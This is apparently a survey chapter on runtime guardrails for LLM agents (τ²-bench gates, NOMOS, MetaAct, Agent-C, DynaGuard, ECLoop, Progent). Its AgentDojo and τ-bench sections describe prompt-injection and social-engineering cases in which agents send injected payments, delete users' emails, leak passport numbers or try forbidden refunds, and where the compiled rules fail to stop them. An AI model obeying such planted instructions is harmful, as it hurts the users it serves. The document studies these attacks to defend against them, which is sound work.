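A gate can avoid stale lists by reading the relevant record just before the action. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this in *Reason Less, Verify More* on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's tools are permissive. For example, the cancellation tool cancels a reservation even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of its failures, GPT-4o-mini left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

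The researchers placed four gates in front of the tools that change data. When the agent proposes a cancellation, one gate reads the reservation and checks the fare class, the booking time, the insurance and whether any flight has departed. If the policy forbids the cancellation, the tool doesn't run and the agent gets the reason. The other gates cover baggage, the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hasn't read.

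GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and a repeat with 750 new runs gave almost the same gain. Its chance of solving a task five times out of five rose more, from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers didn't repeat that test. Guardrails often reduce task success, but here a forbidden cancellation already counts as a failure because it leaves the database wrong, and blocking it lets the agent still find the right answer.

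In one task, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. The gate uses the booking time in the reservation instead of the one the customer gives. The agent handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the gates, and in at most one of 16 without them.

A gate that checks live data can still block correct actions if its rule is wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42, but 40 of those were changes the correct solution required. The cancellation gate was also the only one whose removal lowered the agent's success rate, so it probably accounts for most of the improvement.

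If a gate crashes, this system lets the call through. That keeps a bug in a gate from stopping legitimate work, but it also lets a database timeout switch off the check. A bank would probably prefer to refuse the call. Another agent or an employee might also alter the reservation in the short time after the gate reads it and before the tool changes it. The tool can prevent this by checking and changing the record in a single database transaction.

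Putting the check inside the tool can also make a separate gate unnecessary. Extra gates didn't help in τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many rules. The agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without the gates and 37 with them. Success fell largely because a gate wrongly blocked some retries that the agent had corrected.

Blocking an action doesn't ensure that the agent finds a permitted alternative. In one airline task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five runs. The benefit also depends on how often the agent breaks the rules. Zhang and colleagues built their own gate from the airline policy and found that it raised a large model's success rate from 39% to 54% but didn't help a smaller model that rarely broke the policy.

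### Rules written by a language model

Writing a gate by hand for every sentence of a long policy is slow, so several researchers have tried having a language model write them. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. For the robot, o1 wrote ten rules using 25 of the 250 hazardous cases as examples, and the researchers tested the rules on the other 225.

The paper reports that 95.56% of the cases these rules flagged were hazardous (precision) and that the rules flagged 70.96% of all hazardous cases (recall). They therefore raised few false alarms but missed almost three in ten hazards.

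However, the precision and recall labels may be swapped. The paper also describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is recall, and 215 of 225 test cases is 95.56%. The calculation of the other figure included the safe tasks, which are needed for precision but not for recall. If the labels are swapped, the rules missed only ten hazards, but about three in ten alarms were false. Missed hazards would call for a second safeguard, while false alarms would call for narrower rules.

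The paper's examples include both kinds of mistake. One rule about lit candles didn't check whether the robot was holding one. Another banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

For code, the model-written rules flagged 87.26% of the risky test cases. Many misses came from rules that covered only the files named in the examples and not similar files in the same directory.

In driving, the rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. Two of the failures involved traffic lights. In the third, the model had written a rule that limited the car's speed in fog or rain only in the fast lane. Even a rule that prevented collisions was crude, because it stopped the car suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres.

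### How NOMOS turns a policy into a gate

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, start from the written policy that a company already has. Their compiler, a program that translates the policy into rules, works in four steps:

1. It splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition and to the tools that the condition should guard. The model chooses from a fixed list of conditions that a person has prepared, and it does this five times.
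3. A program without a language model repairs or rejects candidate rules that can't work, and drops those that too few of the five attempts produced.
4. The compiler saves the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

While the agent works, a gate applies the rules without calling a language model. It takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the user approved something. Each approval covers one attempt, so if a booking fails for a technical reason, the user has to confirm again before the agent can retry it.

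The third step catches some serious mistakes. A shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two used to identify customers, so no conversation could have got past identification. In the airline policy, a candidate rule required the customer's approval just to look up a flight's status.

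NOMOS repaired or rejected 29 of 79 airline candidates (37%) and 7 of 53 shop candidates (13%) for such defects. When the researchers switched off all the checks in a separate trial, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules couldn't function.

A defective rule can also block nothing, which is harder to notice. In two test environments, the model gave an email tool a condition that reads the argument `recipient`, but the tool's argument is named `recipients`. The condition found no value and let every email through. An additional check compares the argument names and, if they differ, substitutes a broader condition that can read the tool's arguments.

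These checks show that a rule can run, but not that it means the same as the clause. One telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model turned this into a rule against requesting payment when a bill *was* overdue. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old transcripts, where the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

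Another mistake remained in the final airline rules. The sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that blocks the whole tool for changing flights. That tool also upgrades cabins, which the policy allows even for basic economy, so the gate wrongly blocks upgrades.

Yu and colleagues tested the rules on τ²-bench with Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model. To avoid grading NOMOS by its own rules, they counted violations with a separate handwritten set. In the airline tasks, the share of data-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The 66.3% figure would be 36.8% if one "yes" from the customer could cover several announced changes. The share of runs that completed the task without a counted violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%.

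In the shop, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% of data-changing calls. More than half of the remaining violations involved two policy clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule, one of which restricts where refunds may go. The gate doesn't warn about missing rules, so somebody has to compare the finished set with the policy. On the airline tasks, the compiled rules did at least as well as the handwritten set, with task success of 47.6% against 42.8%.

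### What still got past NOMOS

AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a page of policy for each of its four environments. This gives NOMOS an advantage, since the writers knew the attacks and several clauses name the attacks' targets. The policy for the banking environment became three rules. The agent may pay only recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the transaction history, it may set only a password the user supplied, and it may make changes only if the user has asked for a change in their messages.

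The test used Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B, another open model. The middle column below counts only successful attacks in which a harmful call ran, because AgentDojo's own score can include calls that the gate refused. The last column shows Gemma's results without an attack.

| Environment | Attack success without NOMOS (Gemma / Llama) | Executed attacks with NOMOS (Gemma / Llama) | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with NOMOS |
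|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 46.5% / 44.1% | 0% / 0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% / 59.0% | 0% / 0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% / 60.7% | 0.7% / 1.4% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
| Office | 7.3% / 13.6% | 0% / 0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |

Without the check on argument names, 14.3% of the Slack attacks on Gemma ran, and the office attacks succeeded about as often as with no gate.

The travel figures represent one successful attack out of 140 on Gemma and two out of 140 on Llama. One attack, which worked on both models, added a hotel booking to the user's calendar. The policy allowed only events whose title and participants the user had requested, but the compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for some change. The user had asked for an email, which counted as a change, so the rule allowed the booking.

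In the other attack, Llama emailed the user's passport and credit card numbers to an address that the user had named. The gate applied the policy correctly in allowing this, because the policy banned sending such details only to addresses the user hadn't named.

Some harm doesn't appear in the table because the attacker didn't reach the stated goal. In 8 of 288 attacked bank runs, Gemma sent an injected payment to someone already in the transaction history instead of to the attacker. Llama did this in 11 of 140 runs and sent $41,250 in total. Of this, $40,000 went out in four payments of $10,000 during a task where the user had only asked a question. The policy has no cap on the total, so every payment to a known payee passes.

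In the office, Llama deleted 37 of the user's emails across eight runs on an attacker's orders. The clause was meant to protect emails the assistant hadn't sent itself, but again the rule tested only whether the user had requested some change.

An attacker might also influence the transaction history. Yu and colleagues point out that somebody could become a known counterparty by sending the user an unsolicited payment. AgentDojo's attacks can't create transactions, so the test doesn't measure this risk. A stricter rule could count only people the user has paid before.

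How much the rule disrupts ordinary work depends on where the agent finds its targets. Most bank customers name the payee or have paid them before. But in AgentDojo's bill-paying task, the account number appears only in the bill, so the gate blocks the payment. Such tasks are normal in Slack. For example, a user may ask for a summary of an article that a colleague posted, which requires the agent to open a link it found in a message. The rule treats this link the same as one planted by an attacker, so task success falls by 76 points.

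### MetaAct and rules learned from failures

A written policy covers only the problems its writers expected. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead derives rules from an agent's own failed runs. One of its tests is ScienceWorld, a text game about school experiments. In some tasks, the agent must select the thermometer before it selects the object to measure, and the wrong order can end the game at once.

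The researchers compared two ways of using such a lesson. When they put it in the prompt, the agent still broke the rule in 70% of runs, the same share as with no lesson. When they turned it into a gate, the share fell to zero. In a simulated online shop, the violation rate was 40% with no lesson, 39% with the lesson in the prompt and 1% with the gate. Zhao and colleagues counted violations with the same gates that block them, so the rates with a gate were almost certain to be low. Task scores also rose, by 10.1 points in the game and 8.0 in the shop, which is better evidence that the rules were useful.

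To make a rule, a language model receives records of failed and successful runs, chooses a rule type from a list and fills in the details. A program then tests the rule on old runs and accepts it only if it would have blocked an action in at least 30% of the failed runs while blocking few useful actions. On new records, accepted rules blocked useful actions much less often than rejected ones, but they still blocked some.

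Without such a test, rules can cause an agent to complete far fewer tasks. When Zhao and colleagues ran AgentSpec with model-written rules, the agent completed 33.6% of household tasks and none of the 100 shopping tasks, while a simple agent with no guardrail completed 79.9% and 18%. Zhao and colleagues developed a competing system, so they may not have got the best out of AgentSpec.

The agent also did better when it learned why the gate had refused an action. In a ScienceWorld test with GPT-4.1-mini, giving an explanation without blocking the action raised the score by 5.65 points but didn't prevent all violations. Blocking the action and explaining the refusal raised the score by 8.63 points and prevented all violations.

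MetaAct's menu has only six types of rule. They can:

- require one kind of action before another
- block an immediate repeat that changed nothing
- block an action whose effect has already occurred
- forbid a return to a place the agent has already visited
- replace a vague reference, such as "the substance", with the thing the goal means
- restrict a kind of action to the candidates that the goal describes.

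Limiting rules to six fixed types makes them easier to test, but the model can't write a rule that doesn't fit one of those types. For example, none of them can cap a day's refunds, so the model can't add that limit even if the agent repeatedly overspends.

Learning rules from failures also requires failed runs. A text game can restart after a wrong move, but a company can't let an agent delete its live database to find out which rule was missing. For actions like that, the failed runs would have to come from a simulation.

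## Requiring one action before another: Agent-C

Some rules depend on what the agent has already done. For example, the shop policy in τ-bench requires the agent to identify every customer by email address, or by name and zip code, before doing anything else. In one test, a customer called Sofia Li wanted to return a digital camera and gave the agent an order number. The agent looked up the order and told her the details without checking who she was, so a stranger with the same number would have got them too.

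The call had a valid tool name and a valid order number, so a check on its arguments alone would have found nothing wrong. The agent was also running under DynaGuard, a guardrail that uses a small language model to judge the conversation against the written policy, but DynaGuard allowed the call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this failure to introduce Agent-C, a guardrail for rules about the order of an agent's actions.

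### The order-lookup rule and the refund rule

A `Before` rule lets the agent take one action only if it has already taken another. Simplified, the rule for order lookups is:

```
before(
  get_order_details(order = o),
  f: find_user_id_by_email(email = any),
  output(f) is not an error  and  owner(o) = output(f)
)
```

The agent may read order `o` only after an email lookup, `f`, that returned a customer. `owner(o)` is a state check, a read-only function that fetches a fact from the shop's database. Here it confirms that the customer the agent identified is the one who placed the order. (In the tests, the agent could also identify customers by name and zip code.)

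In one of the paper's attacks, a customer correctly identified herself as Sophia Hernandez, asked to return a laptop from somebody else's order, and insisted that the other account was hers too. With AgentSpec as the guardrail, the agent tried to read the order. Agent-C compared the customer with the order's owner and refused the lookup because they didn't match, and the agent eventually passed the case to a human.

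The rule for refunds also needs a state check. The shop's policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. Agent-C therefore adds this condition to the tool that returns items:

```
same_method(order, payment)  or  payment contains "gift_card"
```

In another test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded her refund through PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal even though the policy in its prompt prohibited this. With Agent-C, it refused and transferred her to a human. The agent's earlier calls don't necessarily show how the customer paid, so a guardrail that checked only those calls could have missed the violation.

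Two more kinds of rule require actions. `After` requires the agent to follow one action with another, such as closing a file it has opened. `Seq` requires the run to contain two actions in a given order. Writing "not" in front of `Seq` forbids that order.

Kamath and colleagues warn that chains of `Before` rules can forbid more than their author intended. Suppose a shop wants the agent to read the returns policy, look up the order, and then issue a refund. One rule could require an order lookup before any refund, and another could require reading the returns policy before any order lookup. Together they produce the right sequence for refunds, but they also stop the agent from looking up an order for someone who only wants a delivery date until it has read the returns policy.

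### How Agent-C checks a call

Agent-C checks each proposed call in five steps:

1. It keeps a record of the run. Each entry contains the tool's name, the arguments, the results of any state checks made just before the call, and the tool's output.
2. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C runs the state checks that the rules require for that tool.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record and translates the record and the rules into formulas of first-order logic, which can express "for every step" and "at some step".
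4. It passes the formulas to Z3, a solver. A solver is a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true at once.
5. If they can, the tool runs and its output goes into the record. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and the model has to write another.

In logic, the order-lookup rule becomes

for every step t: read(o, t) ⇒ there is a step s < t with found(u, s) and owner(o, t) = u.

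If the agent reads order o at step t, it must have found a customer u at an earlier step s, and u must own o at step t.

In Sofia's case, the order lookup is step 1, so the formula requires an identification before step 1, which no later action can supply. The solver finds that the formulas can't all be true, so Agent-C refuses the lookup. If the agent first runs an email lookup that returns Sofia's ID, the order lookup becomes step 2, the formula is satisfied, and Agent-C lets it run.

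The solver leaves future steps open, so it checks whether some continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules, not whether the agent has already done everything they require. This makes no difference for a `Before` rule, because the past is fixed, but it matters a great deal for an `After` rule.

The paper proves that every tool call Agent-C allows leaves the record compatible with the rules. A call runs only if the solver confirms this, so Agent-C blocks the call if the solver exceeds its two-minute limit.

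### Replacing a refused call

Agent-C replaces a refused call differently in open and closed models. With an open model, a developer can read the probability of every possible next token and choose among them, so Agent-C guides the model token by token. It permits only text that fits the format of a tool call, and it checks the type of each argument as soon as the model has written it. If the model writes a word where a number belongs, Agent-C discards that argument and keeps the rest.

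Agent-C can check the ordering rules only once the call is complete. If the solver rejects the call, Agent-C goes back to the point where the model began to write the tool's name, makes the rejected choice less likely, and has the model continue from there.

Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all these probabilities. With Claude or GPT-5, Agent-C sends the whole prompt again and waits for a complete new call. The rules are just as strict, but more of the work goes to waste. Kamath and colleagues measured the difference by running Qwen3-8B, a small open model, both ways:

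| | Shop, token by token | Shop, whole call | Airline, token by token | Airline, whole call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Task success | 42.1% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| Tokens written | 359 | 600 | 415 | 899 |
| Of these, discarded | 18 | 257 | 23 | 498 |

The token counts are averages for each time the program calls the model.

If no attempt passes within a set number of tries, Agent-C calls a harmless tool instead, which adds an error message to the history listing possible reasons for the refusals. The researchers ran Claude at temperature zero, which minimises random variation, so retrying the same prompt usually produces much the same call. For Claude, the error message may therefore matter more than the retries.

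### Rules that require a later action

Suppose an `After` rule requires the agent to close every file it opens. When the agent opens a file, the solver can find a continuation in which the agent closes it, so Agent-C allows the call. It allows each later call for the same reason, so the rule blocks nothing while the run continues.

Agent-C applies the rule when the model tries to finish. It adds a special "end" event to the record, and no tool calls can come after it. If a file is still open, no continuation can close it, so the solver rejects the ending. Agent-C then stops the run with an error status and an empty answer.

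This doesn't close the file, so Schneider's result about "eventually" rules still applies to Agent-C. The paper's guarantee for whole runs covers only runs that end normally, not those that end with the error status. If the machine crashes or somebody kills the program, the final check doesn't happen.

It would be more useful to stop the model from finishing, tell it which file is still open, and give it another turn. Every complete shop rule in the paper uses `Before`, so the τ-bench results provide little evidence of how well `After` rules work in practice.

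### Results on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues ran all 165 shop and airline tasks from τ-bench. They also wrote 34 attacks, half for each business, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a stranger's reservation. They repeated the experiments three times.

Across all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised conformance to the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The attacks lower the starting figures, since without Agent-C both models followed the rules about 86% of the time on ordinary tasks.

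Claude did worst under attack in the shop, where, without Agent-C, it obeyed the rules in 4 of 17 attacks. It completed the attacker's goal in five and broke a rule without completing the goal in the other eight. With Agent-C, no model completed an attacker's goal.

The paper also reports that average task success rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. These averages don't match its own results for the two businesses:

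| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Task success without Agent-C | Task success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The average of these rates, weighted by the number of tasks, rises from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. Every row shows a modest improvement. On the airline tasks, Claude's gain of 1.5 points is less than one extra task out of 50.

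The open models broke the rules far more often. Averaged over three sizes of Qwen3, conformance was 37.79% with no guardrail, 73.8% with DynaGuard, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. The largest of the three, Qwen3-32B, had these results on ordinary tasks:

| Guardrail | Shop conformance | Shop success | Airline conformance | Airline success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
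| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C. Its conformance was lower partly because of the rules Kamath and colleagues wrote for it. They describe AgentSpec as unable to express facts about the tools' data, but a developer could presumably write a Python predicate that looks up an order's owner.

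Agent-C also makes tasks take longer than they would without a guardrail. With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C, compared with 333 without a guardrail, 409 with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard.

### Why DynaGuard did badly here

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) set out to build a judge that can apply any written policy, whereas most such models recognise only fixed categories such as violence or hate speech. They trained it on tens of thousands of conversations, each with a policy and a label for whether the agent had broken it. One of their example rules requires the agent to get the user's consent before it adds anything to a database.

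On a new test of 543 examples, the eight-billion-parameter version of DynaGuard had an F1 score of 73.1%. F1 combines missed violations and false alarms into one number, and 100% is perfect. GPT-4o-mini scored 70.1%, and Llama Guard 3, a judge built around fixed categories, scored 13.1%. DynaGuard did well for its size but still made many mistakes.

DynaGuard has a harder job judging a shop's agent than it had in its own test. Half of the conversations in that test have three turns or fewer, while a τ-bench conversation runs to dozens. Hoover and colleagues also labelled their training data one rule at a time, because general-purpose models judge single rules best. Kamath and colleagues gave DynaGuard the shop's whole policy document, so it might have done better if it had checked each rule separately.

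A judge in this position can wrongly allow some calls and wrongly refuse others. In one shop task, DynaGuard allowed an order lookup before the agent had identified the customer, then refused many of the agent's later calls. Errors like these help explain why Qwen3-32B completed fewer shop tasks with DynaGuard than with no guardrail. When the shop agent was under attack, the attacker achieved its goal in about 10 of 51 runs with DynaGuard and 7 of 51 without it.

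DynaGuard can also explain what an agent did wrong. In a separate test on following instructions, a small model's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8% when it could read DynaGuard's explanation and revise its answer.

### Why enforcement raised task success

Part of the rise comes from how Kamath and colleagues define success, which requires the agent to complete the task without breaking any rule. If an agent looks up Sofia's order too early and then returns the camera correctly, the run fails under this definition, although τ-bench's own scoring could count it as a success. If Agent-C makes the same agent ask for her email address first, the run counts as a success.

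For Claude in the shop, this could account for the whole 3.9-point gain in success rate, since Claude broke a rule in about 7% of ordinary tasks. The paper doesn't report how many of the rule-breaking runs had otherwise completed the task.

Enforcement can also help the agent complete a task. In one task, a customer wanted to exchange two tea kettles. Qwen3-8B first tried the forbidden order lookup, and Agent-C blocked it. The model then identified the customer by name and zip code and completed the exchange. Blocking works well here because the missing step is available, takes little effort and is easy to guess. A forbidden refund has no such missing step, so the agent can at best explain the policy or call a human.

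For the open models, some of the benefit probably comes from better-formed calls. Agent-C controls the format and argument types of each call, which would help a small model even if the shop had no ordering rules.

### What 100% conformance covers

The researchers measured conformance by checking the record after each run. If they used the same formal rules for scoring and enforcement, their proof predicts 100%, and any lower figure would mean a bug. NOMOS avoided this problem by counting violations with a separate set of rules. The conformance figure also doesn't measure whether the formal rules match the written policy, and in several places they don't.

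The refund rule accepts any payment ID that contains "gift_card", but the policy requires a gift card the customer already has. A refund to a stranger's gift card would therefore satisfy the rule, and it could go through unless the return tool itself checks that the card belongs to the customer.

The policy also requires the customer's explicit consent before the agent changes an order. The researchers added a tool called `action_confirmed` to enforce this, and a `Before` rule blocks a cancellation until the agent has called the tool for that order. But the model decides when to call it, and the rule as printed doesn't check the call against what the customer wrote, so the agent could record consent that the customer never gave. NOMOS avoids this problem by taking consent from the user's own messages.

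The shop's policy also has a weak identity check. Anyone who provides an email address belonging to the order's owner satisfies the order-lookup rule, and email addresses are rarely secret. Agent-C enforces this policy faithfully.

A language model can introduce new gaps when it writes the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policy into Agent-C's language. With these generated rules, Qwen3-8B had the same 100% conformance and 42.1% success on ordinary tasks as with the handwritten ones. Kamath and colleagues print both versions of the rule for opening a customer's profile and call both correct. The handwritten one requires the profile to belong to the customer the agent has identified. The generated one, as printed, only requires that the agent has identified someone, so a customer could identify herself and then ask for a stranger's profile. The researchers tested the generated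 rules only on ordinary tasks, which are unlikely to expose that mistake.

### ECLoop: evidence before an edit

Ordering rules can also improve the quality of an agent's work. A coding agent may change a function before looking at the other code that uses it, and break something elsewhere. No safety policy forbids such an edit. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ECLoop, which holds back edits and final submissions until the agent has looked at the relevant evidence.

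A shop can use the same rules for every customer, but each bug needs different evidence. ECLoop therefore first has a language model read the bug report and the code's structure and propose conditions, such as "inspect the callers of a function before editing it". A program without a language model then connects each condition to particular files and functions and drops any that it can't connect. Sometimes the program can't tell which callers matter until the agent proposes an edit.

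The agent can read, search and run diagnostic commands freely. After each step, ECLoop updates the list of missing evidence and shows it to the agent. If the agent proposes an edit too early, ECLoop holds the edit and reports what is missing. After three holds on the same target, it lets the edit through and records the unmet conditions.

This limit would be unacceptable for a refund rule, because an agent could break the rule by asking a fourth time. It makes more sense for edits, because a developer can reverse them and a badly chosen condition could otherwise stop the work permanently.

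Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with hidden tests for the repairs:

| Agent program and model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | −12.1% |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | −6.2% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | −5.4% |
| Codex CLI, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | −1.4% |

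ECLoop's gains are larger than Agent-C's on closed models, and they don't depend on how the researchers define a violation, because the hidden tests check only whether the repair works. In the first row, ECLoop solved 68 bugs that the plain agent had failed on and failed on 9 that the plain agent had solved. The paper attributes the few losses to agents that kept proposing the same edit until ECLoop let it through. Having each model review its own finished repair up to three times slightly lowered its score.

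A smaller test with GPT-5-mini on 100 bugs measured the effects of advice and enforcement separately. With the full system, the agent solved 68 bugs. It solved 58 when ECLoop only listed the missing evidence and never held an edit, and 63 when ECLoop held edits but didn't keep the list in the agent's prompt.

ECLoop can check that the agent opened a file but not that it understood the contents. The same model proposes the conditions and repairs the bug, so it may overlook the same thing twice. A vague bug report makes this worse, because the conditions may then leave out something important.

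### What grows with the length of a run

Agent-C's record grows with every call. If a rule has to compare each call with every earlier one, 30 calls require 435 comparisons and 500 calls require 124,750. The solver reuses work from earlier checks. Kamath and colleagues report the total time for each task but not how the solver's share grows with the number of calls, and τ-bench tasks are short.

Many ordering rules don't need the full record. For the order-lookup rule, a list of the customers the agent has identified would be enough, and a check against it would stay fast after thousands of calls. The solver is more useful when a developer wants to combine many rules without writing a separate program for each.

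Facts are also more likely to change during a long run. An earlier action satisfies a `Before` rule no matter how long ago it happened. If the agent identified a customer at 9:00, that identification still satisfies the rule at 17:00 in the same conversation, even if someone else is now at the keyboard. Dogwood can require that an approval came within the last hour, but Agent-C's language only numbers the steps and doesn't record the time. ECLoop may have a similar problem if an inspection still counts after the agent has rewritten the code it inspected.

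State checks are more current than earlier outputs, because Agent-C reads the database for each proposed call. A rule's author should therefore use state checks for facts that can change, such as an order's status, and earlier outputs for facts that last. The data can still change between the reading and the action, because the solver runs in between and may take up to two minutes. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data, but in a real shop, customers use the website and employees edit orders while the agent works.

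Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined the 66 AgentDojo tasks with at least two tool calls and found that in 56, an early call reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged. For example, an agent might find a free hour in a calendar and book it after a colleague has taken it. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same flaw in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

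Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools detected 14% of the vulnerable plans their agent made. The third defence combined the two tools into one, so the model no longer had to run between the check and the action. In the Slack environment, this cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

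With all three defences, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a drop of about three runs out of 66. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans that the researchers found by hand, but it may include only what the monitor detected.

A gap of 0.07 seconds makes an accident much less likely, but another program can still change the data during that time. Only a database transaction inside the tool would remove the gap.

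## Removing tools for each task: Progent

Agent-C leaves every tool available and controls when the agent may use each one. But most tasks need only a few tools. An agent paying a bill doesn't need the tool that changes the bank password, and if it can't call that tool, no planted instruction can make it change the password.

Security engineers have followed the principle of least privilege since the 1970s, under which a user or program should have only the permissions its task needs. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that this isn't enough when several agents can combine their permissions, but it still limits what one hijacked agent can do. An assistant's account has to cover everything its owner might ask for, so its permissions are always too broad for the task at hand. A program can instead choose a smaller set for each request, but it is hard to know what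 a request needs before the agent starts work on it.

### Hiding a tool or refusing its calls

A guardrail can take a tool away by leaving it off the list in the model's prompt, as AgentCore's gateway does, or by listing it and refusing the calls. Hiding the tool avoids turns wasted on refused calls, but the model then has no information about the tool, so it can't report that a task requires it. The program still has to reject calls to hidden tools, because the model can generate one if, for example, a planted instruction names the tool.

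When a guardrail refuses a call, it can return the reason, so the agent can try something else. Refusal is also the only choice when the task needs the tool but some of its arguments are dangerous, as when the agent with the bill needs to send money but must not send it to an attacker.

AgentDojo includes a simple defence that removes whole tools. Before the agent reads any outside data, a model selects the tools the task needs, based on the user's request and the list of tools, and the program removes the rest. Debenedetti and colleagues report that this tool filter lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. In many of their test cases, the user only wants to read something, while the attacker wants to send or change something. For example, an agent can summarise emails without the tool for sending them.

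The filter can't help when the user's task and the attack need the same tools, which happens in 17% of AgentDojo's test cases. It also works less well when the agent learns what to do from a tool's result, such as when a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email. The model that picks the tools then lacks the information to pick the right ones. Allowing extra tools gives an attacker more to work with, but leaving out a needed tool may stop the task.

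### Rules on tools and their arguments

Progent makes finer distinctions, because its rules can depend on a call's arguments. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, define a policy as a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. For a bill of $240 from a company with account number 7731, a simplified policy could be:

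```
allow read_file  when path == "bill-december-2023.txt"
allow send_money when recipient == "7731" and amount <= 240
```

Progent checks a tool's `forbid` rules before its `allow` rules and refuses any call that matches neither. The check runs between the agent and its tools, either inside the agent's program or in a separate proxy server. The proxy can guard a product whose code the user can't change, as long as the product sends its tool calls through it.

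A company, a developer and a user can each add general policies that apply to every task, and these policies have a fixed order of priority. Progent checks the highest-priority policy first and moves to the next one only if no rule matches the call. If the company's policy forbids deleting databases, no lower-priority policy can permit it.

A policy for one task can't override a general `allow` either. Suppose the company allows all payments below $1,000. A task's policy then can't restrict these payments to account 7731, because Progent accepts them before checking that policy. General permissions should therefore cover only tools that are harmless in every task.

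Under Progent's algorithm, a task's policy can't allow calls that the general policy explicitly forbids, but it can allow any call that the general policy doesn't mention. This contradicts the paper's claim that a task's policy can never allow more than the general policy does. The AgentDojo tests depend on the task's policy allowing more, because the general policy there allows only tools that read data and the task's policy has to add the rest.

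### What the agent learns after a refusal

Progent can respond to a forbidden call by ending the run, asking the user, or sending the agent a message. The researchers mostly used a message that explains why the call was blocked, tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments", and repeats the user's original request.

The repetition may account for some of the effect. One of AgentDojo's simple defences only repeats the user's request after each tool result, and an earlier version of the Progent paper reports that this cut attack success from 41.2% to 25.9%.

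Encouraging the agent to try other tools helps it finish the task if the policy is sound. In one of the earlier version's tests, an attacker had planted misleading examples in the knowledge base of an agent that answered questions about hospital records. The examples led the agent to call a function that deletes the database. Progent blocked the call, and the agent rewrote its code and could then answer the question. But if the policy has a gap, the same message leads a hijacked agent to look for it.

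### Paying the bill step by step

Few people would write a new policy for every errand. Progent therefore has a language model draft one from the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. The drafting model hasn't yet read anything from outside, so a prompt injection can't influence it. (Progent assumes that the user is honest.)

The draft can only be as precise as the request. "Pay the bill in this file" contains neither the account number nor the amount. After a tool call, Progent can therefore update the policy:

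1. A model reads the request and the tool call, but not the result, and decides whether the result could matter for the policy.
2. If it could, a model reads the result and writes a new policy.
3. Z3, the solver that Agent-C also uses, compares the new policy with the old one.

Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

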